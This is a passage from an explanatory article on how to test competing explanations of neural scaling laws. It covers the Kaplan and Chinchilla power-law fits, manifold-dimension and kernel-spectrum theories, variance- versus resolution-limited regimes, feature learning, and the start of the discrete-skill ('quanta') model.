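# How to test rival explanations of neural scaling laws

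## Scaling laws and what an explanation of them must predict

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data and the computation used in training grow. The formula is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the removable part of the error by the same factor. The pattern holds across many language and image tasks and over several orders of magnitude, and developers rely on it to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. In a long survey of deep learning theory, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody yet knows why the error follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

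### The quantities and a worked example

The test loss is a network's average error on data it did not see in training. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 nats (natural-logarithm units). A model with a loss of 2 nats gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

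Three quantities measure scale. N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. D is the number of training tokens, or of training examples if the data are not text. C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. For a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, C is about 6ND if training uses each token once. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, takes about twice as many operations.

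With ample data, the loss as a function of network size is

L(N) = L∞ + A·N^(−α_N)

and with a large enough network, the loss as a function of data is

L(D) = L∞ + B·D^(−α_D).

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because more than one word can be plausible at a given point in a text. The rest of the loss is reducible. The scaling exponents α_N and α_D determine how fast it shrinks, and the coefficients A and B set its scale. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α_N·log N, which is a straight line with slope −α_N. The line is straight only if L∞ is subtracted first, and L∞ cannot be observed directly.

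Small differences in the exponent have a large effect on how much the loss falls as N grows. At α_N = 0.08, a tenfold increase in N multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.08), or 0.83, a 17% reduction. At α_N = 0.35, the factor is 0.45, a 55% reduction. Halving the reducible loss takes about 7 times as many parameters when α_N is 0.35 and about 5,800 times as many when it is 0.08.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

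Both exponents in that example lie close to published values. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and fitted

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076 and L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095.

N_c and D_c are constants that depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The proportions of the network hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could change fortyfold while the loss moved by a few percent. For the case in which parameters and data are both limited, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a joint law,

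L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

which turns into one of the two simple laws when the other resource is unlimited. They also found that the best model size for a given budget grows as C^0.73, so that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger network and only a little into more text. The large models of the next two years followed suit. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and each saw only about 300 billion tokens.

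Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a joint law with an explicit irreducible loss:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

They interpret the constant 1.69 as the entropy of natural text. The term in N is the extra loss from using a finite network, even a perfectly trained one. The term in D is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Minimising the sum at fixed compute C = 6ND gives an optimal N that grows as C^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and an optimal D that grows as C^(α_N/(α_N + α_D)). The two fitted exponents are similar, so model and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Two other estimation methods in the same work led to the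 same conclusion.

To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. According to the formula, it did better because Gopher had been trained on too little text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, with 0.25 from the data term and 0.05 from the size term, and Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, with 0.16 from data and 0.08 from size.

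Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often exceed it because the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, which engineers lower gradually over a planned run. Kaplan's group used one schedule for all its models, and the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, so short training looked worse than it was. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points instead to how parameters are counted. Kaplan's parameter count, N, leaves out the embedding parameters, the table that turns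 tokens into vectors, and the paper recovers the discrepancy with small transformers by including or excluding them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenges the confidence intervals in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla results.

The gap between 0.076 and 0.34 also looks larger than it is. Kaplan's formulas have no irreducible loss, so their exponents describe the fall of the whole loss. If the Chinchilla law with unlimited data is treated the same way, the whole loss drops from 2.46 to 2.04 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, a slope of 0.08 on a log-log plot. The same curve therefore yields 0.34 or 0.08 depending on whether the irreducible loss is subtracted first. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this constant can make an exponent less than half its correct value. This does not entirely discredit Kaplan's result, since the Chinchilla curve bends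 (over the next tenfold increase its slope is only 0.04) and Kaplan's group saw no bend at the upper end of its range. But anyone who claims that a theory matches the measured exponent has to say whether the theory describes the whole loss or only the reducible part.

### Three kinds of experiment

A second source of confusion is that researchers use the words "scaling law" for three different experiments.

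In parameter scaling, the network grows while data are plentiful. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 comes from models trained nearly to convergence on the full body of text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar exponent, 0.083, for Pythia, a family of open models each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The fit excluded the largest Pythia model, with 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, which fell off the trend. Perhaps 300 billion tokens were no longer plentiful for a model of that size, or the irreducible loss had become noticeable.

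Data scaling over repeated passes measures how loss changes with the amount of text when a large network's size is fixed. Kaplan and colleagues obtained their exponent of 0.095 by training a 36-layer model on subsets of their corpus and stopping each run once the test loss stopped falling. Because training can repeat the text for as long as that helps, the information in the text limits the network's performance.

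Large language models are instead usually trained in a single pass. The model reads fresh text at every step, so D equals the number of steps S times the number of tokens per step. More data then also means more parameter updates, and the loss curve alone cannot show whether the extra data or the extra updates lowered the loss. The D term of the Chinchilla law comes from such runs. Its exponent of 0.28 and Kaplan's 0.095 therefore come from different kinds of experiments, as well as different treatments of the irreducible loss.

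Reported exponents in the number of training steps (written α_S where the distinction matters) vary widely. Kaplan and colleagues report 0.76, while Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06 on the training curves of Pythia models. The two figures measure different things. Kaplan's exponent describes only the excess over the loss the same network would reach at convergence, with steps counted as if every batch were very large.

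Theorists disagree about whether scaling with data differs fundamentally from scaling with training steps. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the two exponents are equal but for different reasons, and they note that published "data" exponents may be either kind. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that single-pass data scaling is really step scaling, and that a model with enough varied text might improve just as well by taking more steps on text it has already read. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, hold that the amount of text limits which regularities a model can detect, and they ran their experiments so that neither network size nor compute was the constraint. A researcher would learn little about their theory from a single-pass curve, or about Liu and Gore's from a repeated-pass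 curve with early stopping.

### Beyond the straight line

A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence for any particular cause, because several unrelated mechanisms produce one. A good explanation must do more, most obviously predict the exponent. Simon and colleagues call predicting exponents from first principles a decisive test, and judge that no framework yet passes it across realistic settings. A prediction here means a value computed from measurements of the data or the network, without looking at the loss curve. Many theories fall short because they derive the power law in the loss from another power law, say in how often a model needs each skill. Unless someone measures that second law independently, the exponent remains unexplained.

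Researchers disagree about what kind of number a scaling exponent should be. Simon and colleagues remark that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions. Liu and Gore maintain that for current language models the exponents are one-third in both data and parameters, and the Chinchilla values of 0.28 and 0.34 are close enough not to rule this out.

An explanation should also predict whether and how the exponent changes when the data or the network changes. If the exponent is determined by the data, training on simpler text or a different kind of image should change the slope of the scaling line. If it is determined by the network, the same change should only move the line up or down. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, caution against assuming that exponents are universal properties of a dataset, since they can depend on how the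 data were prepared and on whether the network learns new features during training or keeps those it started with.

The difference between the coefficient and the exponent also matters financially. Halving the coefficient A at α_N = 0.35 has the same effect as increasing the number of parameters sevenfold, whatever the model's size. Raising the exponent helps more as models get larger. Barkeshli and colleagues give this as a reason to care about the origin of the laws, because anyone who knows what sets the exponents may learn how far they can be raised.

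Finally, an explanation must predict what changes inside the model as its size increases. The loss is an average over many tokens, and very different processes can produce the same average. The prediction of a particular token may improve suddenly at a certain model size or gradually with size. A larger network may represent more features of its input, or the same features with less interference. It may also use words further back in the text. Researchers can check each of these directly, and two theories that predict the same exponent may differ on them.

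The main explanations fall into four families, three of which put the cause in the data.

- **Smooth functions and spectra:** the network approximates a smooth function on data that vary in only a limited number of independent directions, or learns the patterns in the data from the strongest to the weakest, and the exponent follows from the number of directions or from how quickly the patterns weaken.
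- **Discrete skills:** Michaud and colleagues propose that a model acquires separate pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are useful, and that this usefulness itself follows a power law.
- **Longer context:** Cagnetta and colleagues argue that more training text lets a model exploit correlations between words that stand further apart, so that two measurable statistics of the text determine α_D.
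- **Fixed exponents:** the network and its loss function set the exponents almost regardless of the data, as when Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive a loss inversely proportional to a network's width from the crowding of many features into too few dimensions.

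## Learning a smooth function on a data manifold, or the modes of a spectrum

The first family of explanations treats a neural network as approximating a target function, which gives the right answer or set of probabilities for each input and changes smoothly as the input changes. A larger network, or one trained on more examples, can approximate the target more finely, and the reducible loss measures the remaining error. The exponent then depends on how many directions the target can vary in, because a function of many variables takes far more pieces to approximate than a function of few.

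Data usually vary in far fewer independent directions than there are input coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, but almost every setting of them looks like static, and photographs of real things occupy a thin, curved region of that space, called a manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. For example, the surface of a ball has d = 2, although the ball sits in three-dimensional space. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) cites estimates of d of about 20 to 40 for common image collections. It also points out that classical theory predicts much slower learning than anyone observes if the full number of coordinates is used in place of d.

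### Dividing the manifold into cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a formula for α_N from this idea. They start with a smooth function on a d-dimensional unit cube and assume unlimited data, so that only model size matters.

Cut the cube into small cells of side s. There are s^(−d) of them. If the model spends a fixed number of parameters on each cell, then N grows as s^(−d), and the width of a cell shrinks as

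s ∝ N^(−1/d).

Suppose first that the model predicts one constant value per cell. Across a cell the target changes by an amount proportional to s, so the error is proportional to s, and the mean squared error to s², or N^(−2/d). Now let the model fit a sloping plane in each cell. The plane absorbs the steady part of the change and leaves only the curvature, which produces an error proportional to s². Squaring it gives

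L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d), so α_N ≈ 4/d.

The sloping planes are the relevant case for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, because such a network always computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The same exponent applies to the cross-entropy. When the predicted and true probabilities are close, the excess of the cross-entropy over the irreducible loss grows as the square of their difference, so it again scales as the fourth power of the cell width.

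At d = 20 the formula gives α_N = 0.2. Halving the width of every cell takes about a million (2^20) times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16. At d = 4 the same improvement would take only 16 times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the step from cubes to real networks is a conjecture. A network does not lay out a grid, and it can have many more flat pieces than parameters. They argue that N still measures its effective capacity because the network cannot adjust those pieces independently. The formula is also strictly a bound, α_N ≥ 4/d, which becomes an equality only for a generic function, meaning one with no simple structure that a network could exploit. For example, if the target is a sum of functions of separate groups of variables, a network can learn each function in its own block and add the results. The exponent should then depend on the dimension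 of the largest group instead of the total dimension.

### Tests on synthetic functions and images

Testing the formula requires measuring d independently of the exponent, so Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between data points. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional manifold, the share of points with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d), so d can be estimated from the distribution of ratios. They applied this method to the activations in a network's last hidden layer because they took the relevant manifold to contain only what the network needs for its task. The method is fairly accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and usually underestimates higher dimensions.

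Their cleanest experiment used synthetic data. A randomly initialised "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 input variables, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited fresh random inputs. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), the expanded version of the work, reports fits of d = 4.08/α_N for students trained with cross-entropy and d = 3.9/α_N + 0.71 for those trained with squared error. Both coefficients of 1/α_N are close to the predicted 4.

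The agreement is worse if one uses the number of input variables the experimenters chose. That number also rises in proportion to 1/α_N, but with a slope of more than 5, possibly because random teachers don't make full use of all their inputs. When Sharma and Kaplan generated 5,000 teachers and kept the most nonlinear, the slope fell to 4.6. The method of measuring d may explain some of the remaining gap.

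Two variations tested the mechanism more sharply, and both produced departures from α_N = 4/d that the theory had predicted. In the first, the students minimised the error raised to a power p instead of its square. The cell argument gives α_N = 2p/d for this case, and the measured exponents matched it as p varied with d fixed at about 7. In the second, the teacher was a sum of separate functions. With two functions of three variables each, the students' activations had a measured dimension of 5.5, but 4/α_N was only 2.5, close to the dimension of one function alone. With one function of three variables and one of six, the measured dimension was 7.9 and 4/α_N was 5.8, compared with 5.3 for the six-variable function alone.

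Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) on four sets of real images: CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and SVHN (house numbers).

| Dataset | 4/α_N from the test loss | Measured dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| SVHN | 10.7 | 11.4 |
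| MNIST | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Three of the four match within about 8%. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The CIFAR-10 networks ranged only from about 5,000 to 70,000 parameters, because larger ones overfitted, and the results on the other three datasets followed power laws even less closely. Using the training loss instead of the test loss changes the CIFAR-10 figure from 17.8 to 14.2.

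For CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan also cite results from more powerful networks. The exponent for the error rate is about 0.5, so 4/α_N is about 8, which matches the measured dimension. But that dimension is half the earlier value, although the pictures are the same, so d describes the data as a particular kind of network represents them. Sharma and Kaplan accept this and expect better architectures to have smaller d. This means that nobody can compute the exponent from the pictures without first training a network.

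### Tests on language models

Language models have much smaller exponents, which should mean a much larger dimension. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.076 for α_N, 4/α_N is about 53. Sharma and Kaplan ran the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 10,000 text sequences and measured the dimension of its activations at the last token of each. The measured dimension was above 90 in every layer but the first.

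This satisfies the inequality, since 4/90 is 0.044 and the observed exponent is larger, but any sufficiently large dimension would have satisfied it. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, a range that includes 53. Sharma and Kaplan don't count this result, because a prediction also depends on what the model has computed from earlier tokens, and only the last layer combines all of that information. They say they do not know why the equality fails.

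The formula describes the exponent of the reducible loss, and for that exponent the agreement is even worse. With the Chinchilla value of 0.34, 4/α_N is about 12, and the measured dimension is more than seven times that.

Havrilla and Liao later made a more rigorous attempt. They proved that a suitable transformer, trained on data from a d-dimensional manifold, reaches a squared error that falls at least as fast as D^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, and that a transformer can approximate the target with a squared error that falls as N^(−2β/d). The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the target is: moving the input by a distance r changes the target by at most a constant times r^β. For language they assume β = 1, which gives

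α_D = 2/(2 + d) and α_N = 2/d.

They then trained models with 125 million parameters on three collections (web text, simple stories and computer code) and estimated d from a transformer's vector representations of the text. The predicted α_D was within 0.02 of the measured value on all three. The estimate of d also changed little with model size or context length, as it should if it reflects the data. For α_N they used two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and the predictions were less accurate.

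An error of 0.02 matters because language exponents are small. At α_D = 0.095, the value that Kaplan and colleagues found, an error of 0.02 either way is consistent with any dimension from about 15 to 25. Havrilla and Liao also assume less smoothness than Sharma and Kaplan, so their version of the theory predicts an α_N of 2/d rather than 4/d. An α_N of 0.076 therefore implies a dimension of 26 in their version and 53 in Sharma and Kaplan's. Until someone measures how smooth the target is, the theory's prediction for a given dimension is uncertain by a factor of two.

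### From cells to modes

A smooth function can also be written as a sum of simple patterns, much as a musical tone is a sum of a fundamental and overtones. The spectral version of the theory uses this sum and is easier to solve exactly.

The spectral explanation applies most directly to kernel methods, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features of the input and learn only the weights. A network with extremely wide layers, trained so that its internal weights barely move, is equivalent to a kernel method. Its features are the derivatives of its output with respect to each parameter. Its kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are in terms of those features. Any kernel, combined with a distribution of inputs, has a set of independent patterns called modes. The eigenvalue λ_k of mode k measures how strongly the features vary along that pattern, and the sorted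 list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the average error that remains in each mode after training on D examples. Apart from a factor common to all modes, it is

E_k ∝ w_k² λ_k / (1 + λ_k/κ)²,

where w_k is the weight of mode k in the target and κ is a threshold that falls as D grows. In modes with eigenvalues far above κ, the error is nearly gone. In modes far below it, learning has hardly begun. More data lowers the threshold and brings weaker modes within reach, so that the model fits the target from the strongest pattern to the weakest. The calculation agreed closely with simulations on synthetic data and on MNIST, for kernel methods and for wide networks.

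The power law in the loss follows if the spectrum is itself a power law. Let λ_k = k^(−(1+α)), let the target put equal weight on every feature, and suppose that the model has learned the first K modes perfectly and the rest not at all. The remaining error is the tail of the sum:

L ∝ Σ_{k>K} k^(−(1+α)) ≈ K^(−α)/α.

For such a spectrum, the threshold falls as data is added so that each new example brings in roughly one more mode, making K proportional to D. If there are fewer features than examples, K is instead proportional to the number of features, which in this equivalence is the number of parameters N. With α = 0.3, the modes beyond the first thousand hold about 11% of the total variance, and those beyond the first million hold 1.3%. Because the remaining variance shrinks gradually, the loss keeps falling for as long as the spectrum continues.

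In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) found approximate power-law spectra in the pixels of CIFAR-10 and in GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors for the tokens of Wikipedia articles. The power laws start at about the tenth eigenvalue and hold over a few orders of magnitude. Both end abruptly, since a spectrum cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than the data have coordinates. This is a problem for the theory because networks with millions of parameters still improve as they grow.

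Their answer is that nonlinear features extend the spectrum. When they passed CIFAR-10 images through a random linear map into a larger space, the new eigenvalues were all zero. When they applied a ReLU after the same kind of map, the power law continued further as they added features, up to the limit set by the number of images. They then solved a simplified model in which the data come from a hidden space with M dimensions and a power-law spectrum, and found that with well-chosen regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) the loss is very nearly

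L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α.

While N and D are much smaller than M, the model reproduces the power laws and the plateaus that appear when one resource is limited. It did not produce a scaling law for data without a power-law spectrum, such as pure random noise.

### Where the spectrum comes from

These derivations assume that the spectrum follows a power law. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (March 2026) describes this power-law decay as a key ingredient of models of scaling laws and treats what controls its exponent as still needing explanation. It calculates how a power law in the data carries over to the features when a network projects the data at random and applies a nonlinearity.

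*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) connects the spectrum to the manifold's dimension through a classical result that goes back to Hermann Weyl. If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues must fall with rank k at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)).

On a torus, a space that wraps around in each of its d directions, the modes are waves with a whole-number frequency in every direction. The number of waves with frequencies up to f grows as f^d, so the k-th wave has a frequency of about k^(1/d). If a kernel has t continuous derivatives, its coefficients must fall at least as fast as f^(−(d+t)). Substituting k^(1/d) for f shows that the k-th wave's coefficient falls at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)). In more dimensions there are more waves near each frequency, so a model has to learn more of them before it reaches higher frequencies.

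Bahri and colleagues expect generic kernels to only just meet this limit, which would give α = t/d. The exponent would then be a measure of smoothness divided by the dimension in both theories, with t as the measure in the spectral theory and 4 in the cell theory.

In simulations of their own data model, Maloney and colleagues confirmed that the intrinsic dimension d, measured from distances between neighbouring points, is inversely proportional to α and does not depend on the size M of the hidden space. But their fit was d = 12/α, whereas the cell formula gives d = 4/α. The fit is consistent with the inequality α_N ≥ 4/d, and the larger exponent is perhaps unsurprising, since the target in their model is a simple weighted sum. A measured dimension therefore determines the exponent only for targets as irregular as the theory assumes.

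### Four regimes, two of which reveal nothing about the data

Bahri and colleagues also showed that some power laws in loss curves are unrelated to how finely the model approximates the target function. They distinguish four regimes by which resource grows and which is scarce.

| What grows | What stays fixed | How the loss approaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A small network, with far more examples than parameters | 1/D |
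| Width of the network | A small dataset, with far fewer examples than the width | 1/width |
| Data | A network so large that its size no longer matters | D^(−α_D), with α_D proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | A dataset so large that its size no longer matters | N^(−α_N), with α_N proportional to 1/d |

The first two are variance-limited. A small network with plenty of data will end up close to the best solution it can represent, with its weights shifted from that solution by random amounts of about 1/√D that depend on the particular sample. On average over many samples, shifts in opposite directions cancel, leaving an effect proportional to their variance, which is 1/D. The exponent is therefore 1 for any data and any architecture, provided that training is smooth enough. A very wide network on a small dataset behaves similarly, except that the random variation is between initialisations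 rather than samples. Since the number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of its width, an exponent of 1 in width is an exponent of 1/2 in N.

Bahri and colleagues checked this by training networks of about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about a hundred examples. The measured exponents were close to 1 across fully connected and convolutional networks, several image datasets and two loss functions.

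The last two rows are resolution-limited, and the manifold theory is meant to explain their exponents. Models built from random features of MNIST images showed all four regimes, and their resolution-limited exponents for both parameters and data matched the measured decay of the spectrum. Deep student networks learning from a deep teacher gave α_D close to 4/d. Bahri and colleagues describe the relation between α_D and the intrinsic dimension as less clear on standard image datasets, so the good match for parameters that Sharma and Kaplan found on three of four datasets does not clearly extend to data.

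Testing a theory of scaling requires knowing which regime an experiment is in. An exponent of 1 in data can arise simply because the network is too small for its dataset. Liu and colleagues derive a loss that falls as 1/width from the crowding of features. The second row could also explain such a loss, but only if the width exceeds the number of training examples. In large language models the width is smaller by many orders of magnitude, so the second row can't be the cause.

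### Networks that learn their features

Kernel theories assume that a network's features stay fixed during training. Real networks change their features, and most researchers think this is why deep learning works so well. Maloney and colleagues suggest that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model produces power laws and plateaus without it. They may be right about why power laws exist, but evidence suggests that feature learning affects the exponent. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones.

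In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) calculated how large the effect can be in a solvable model, a two-layer linear network that can strengthen or weaken its initial features as it trains. When the features are frozen, gradient descent learns each mode at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, and the loss falls as t^(−β), where t is the number of steps and β measures how much of the target lies in the strong modes. A low β means a hard task.

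If the features can change, the network amplifies those that help, and this speeds up the learning of the modes still to come. Suppose that the loss now falls as t^(−χ). In the model, the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so that t steps accomplish what t^(2−χ) steps would have with frozen features. The loss must therefore fall as t^(−β(2−χ)), and consistency requires χ = β(2 − χ), or

χ = 2β/(1 + β).

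When β = 0.5, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles the exponent. When β is above 1, feature learning lowers the loss but does not change the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues consider β below 1 the realistic case, based on the spectra of real datasets.

The prediction held for ReLU networks learning functions on a circle, where the choice of function sets β, and for an enlarged set of a million MNIST-like digits. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, the loss followed the predicted slope for a while and then fell faster. Real networks evidently gain something from feature learning that the model lacks, possibly the ability to create new features. The model can only reweight the N features it started with.

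That restriction also limits what we can conclude from the model about α_N, which is the same with and without feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues imposed the restriction because without it even a network with a single feature could learn the whole target, and there would be no scaling with N. So the unchanged α_N is close to an assumption, and a network that builds new features might well have a different α_N.

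Defenders of the spectral theory can reasonably reply that the spectrum should be measured on the features after training, much as Sharma and Kaplan measured d in a trained network. But the theory then explains the exponent by a property that training produced, and it is incomplete without an explanation of why training produced that spectrum.

### Whether text has a manifold

The idea of a smooth function fits images better than text. A photograph's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but there is no tiny step from the word "cat" to the word "dog", and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

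The usual answer is that the manifold lies inside the model. A transformer turns each token into a vector and computes with continuous quantities from then on, and its output probabilities vary smoothly with those vectors. Sharma and Kaplan define a language model's manifold as the set of features the model needs to predict the next token, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space of all texts.

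Their own measurements, however, are hard to reconcile with a single manifold. GPT-2's activations had a dimension above 90 across separate passages, but only about 7 among the 1,024 tokens of one passage. They conclude that the structure depends on the scale of measurement and that a single dimension may not describe it. The cell argument requires a constant d, because language models follow a nearly straight line on log-log axes over several orders of magnitude, and a changing d would bend that line.

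The spectra of text have a different weakness. Maloney and colleagues used a fixed embedding, which assigns a token the same vector wherever it occurs. Their power law therefore describes the vocabulary of Wikipedia as GPT-2 encodes it, not how words combine, which is most of what a language model has to learn. These weaknesses don't show that the smooth-function view is wrong for language, but the view still lacks a measurement on text that is independent of a trained model and precise enough to refute it.

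### What this view predicts that others need not

The central prediction is that the exponent follows from the intrinsic dimension d or the decay of the spectrum. Anything that changes the dimension of the inputs as the network represents them should therefore change the exponent. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images changed the exponent but merging the classes into broader ones did not, which fits this prediction. Architecture should affect the exponent only through d. Sharma and Kaplan did not test that claim, which would require measuring both α_N and d across several architectures.

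If networks reduce a smooth discrepancy, then penalising its fourth power instead of its square should double the exponent. There is no obvious reason to expect this from a network that acquires discrete skills, each either present or absent. So far the evidence comes only from synthetic teachers, but the test needs no estimate of d and would be easy to repeat on real data.

As networks grow, they should draw finer distinctions on the same manifold without increasing its dimension. Sharma and Kaplan found that the measured dimension rose by only about 10% over the range of sizes they trained, for both student and CIFAR-10 networks. They also predict that the logarithm of the largest size at which the power law still holds grows in proportion to d. Their main test of this was weak because they recorded the size at which the loss reached a fixed value, which follows almost automatically from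 α_N ≈ 4/d.

Improvement should be gradual on individual inputs as well as on average. As the network grows, cells shrink everywhere on the manifold, and a typical mode of a smooth kernel extends over much of it, so each increase in size should slightly improve many predictions. A token whose loss stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then drops suddenly would be hard to reconcile with either explanation.

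## Learning discrete skills in order of how often they are used

If networks learn in separate pieces, that would explain why the loss on one token can drop suddenly. On this view, a network either has a piece of knowledge or lacks it. A larger network, or one trained on more data, has more of the pieces, and the average loss falls smoothly because it combines many small drops. Michaud and colleagues call the pieces quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, a method for adding large numbers, or the ability to give the next number in a numbered list.

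### A learner that only memorises

The idea has a simpler forerunner, which deals with data alone. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error could fall as a power law with any exponent. His data consist of separate items, each with a fixed label, and item i turns up with probability θ_i. The learner stores every labelled item it meets. It answers correctly when an item comes back and fails on anything new, so its expected error after D examples is the probability that the next item is one it has never seen:

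E(D) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D.

Items much more common than 1/D have almost certainly appeared by then, and items much rarer almost certainly have not. The error is therefore roughly the total probability of all items rarer than 1/D. Suppose that the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, θ_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), where i is the item's rank from most to least common. The boundary then lies at a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The probabilities beyond rank i add up to about i^(−α), which gives

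E(D) ∝ D^(−α/(1+α)).

If m items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. Of the cases Hutter worked out, only the Zipf distribution produced exponents well below 1, like those of real networks.

Words, an obvious candidate for the items, are a borderline case because a word's frequency in ordinary text is about inversely proportional to its rank. This puts both α and the predicted exponent close to zero. Hutter tried the first 20,469 words of a book and got a reasonable but imperfect power law. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once, and on any finite list the error must eventually fall exponentially. To reproduce the α_D of 0.095 that Kaplan's group measured, α would have to be about 0.105, so the items would have to be slightly more unequal in frequency than words are.

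Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for scaling with data. Its learner can't generalise at all, and the model leaves out network size.

### From use frequencies to exponents

Michaud and colleagues replaced the items with skills. A network that has learned to add can solve sums it has never seen, so it needs to learn the skill only once. Their theory rests on three premises:

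- A prediction problem breaks up into quanta, each of which a network has learned either completely or not at all.
- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
- The use frequency of the k-th quantum, which is the share of tokens on which it improves the prediction, is p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)).

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also makes the simplifying assumptions that each token depends on a single quantum and that learning a quantum always lowers the loss on its tokens from the same value b to the same value a. The most useful quanta are then the ones used most often.

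A network that has learned n quanta has the loss a on some tokens and b on the rest, because nothing is half learned. Since networks learn in order of use, the missing quanta are exactly those ranked beyond n:

L(n) = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k.

Only now does the power law in the frequencies come in. It makes the sum proportional to n^(−α), so

L(n) ≈ L∞ + c·n^(−α),

where L∞ equals a and c is a constant.

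The result implies a very long tail of rarely used quanta when α is small. With α = 0.083, the exponent of the Pythia models, a network that had learned a million quanta would still lack the one it needed on about 30% of tokens. With the Chinchilla value of 0.34, it would lack the one it needed on less than 1%.

The assumption of equal benefit is not critical. Suppose a network that lacks a quantum predicts tokens from their overall frequency, so that rarer quanta bring a larger gain. Michaud and colleagues show that the loss then contains an extra term, n^(−α)·log n, which bends the line only slightly.

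Nothing so far mentions parameters or data. To get α_N, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, and

α_N = α.

For α_D, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D·p_k uses of quantum k, so the last quantum learned satisfies D·p_n = τ. Its rank n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and

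α_D = α/(1+α).

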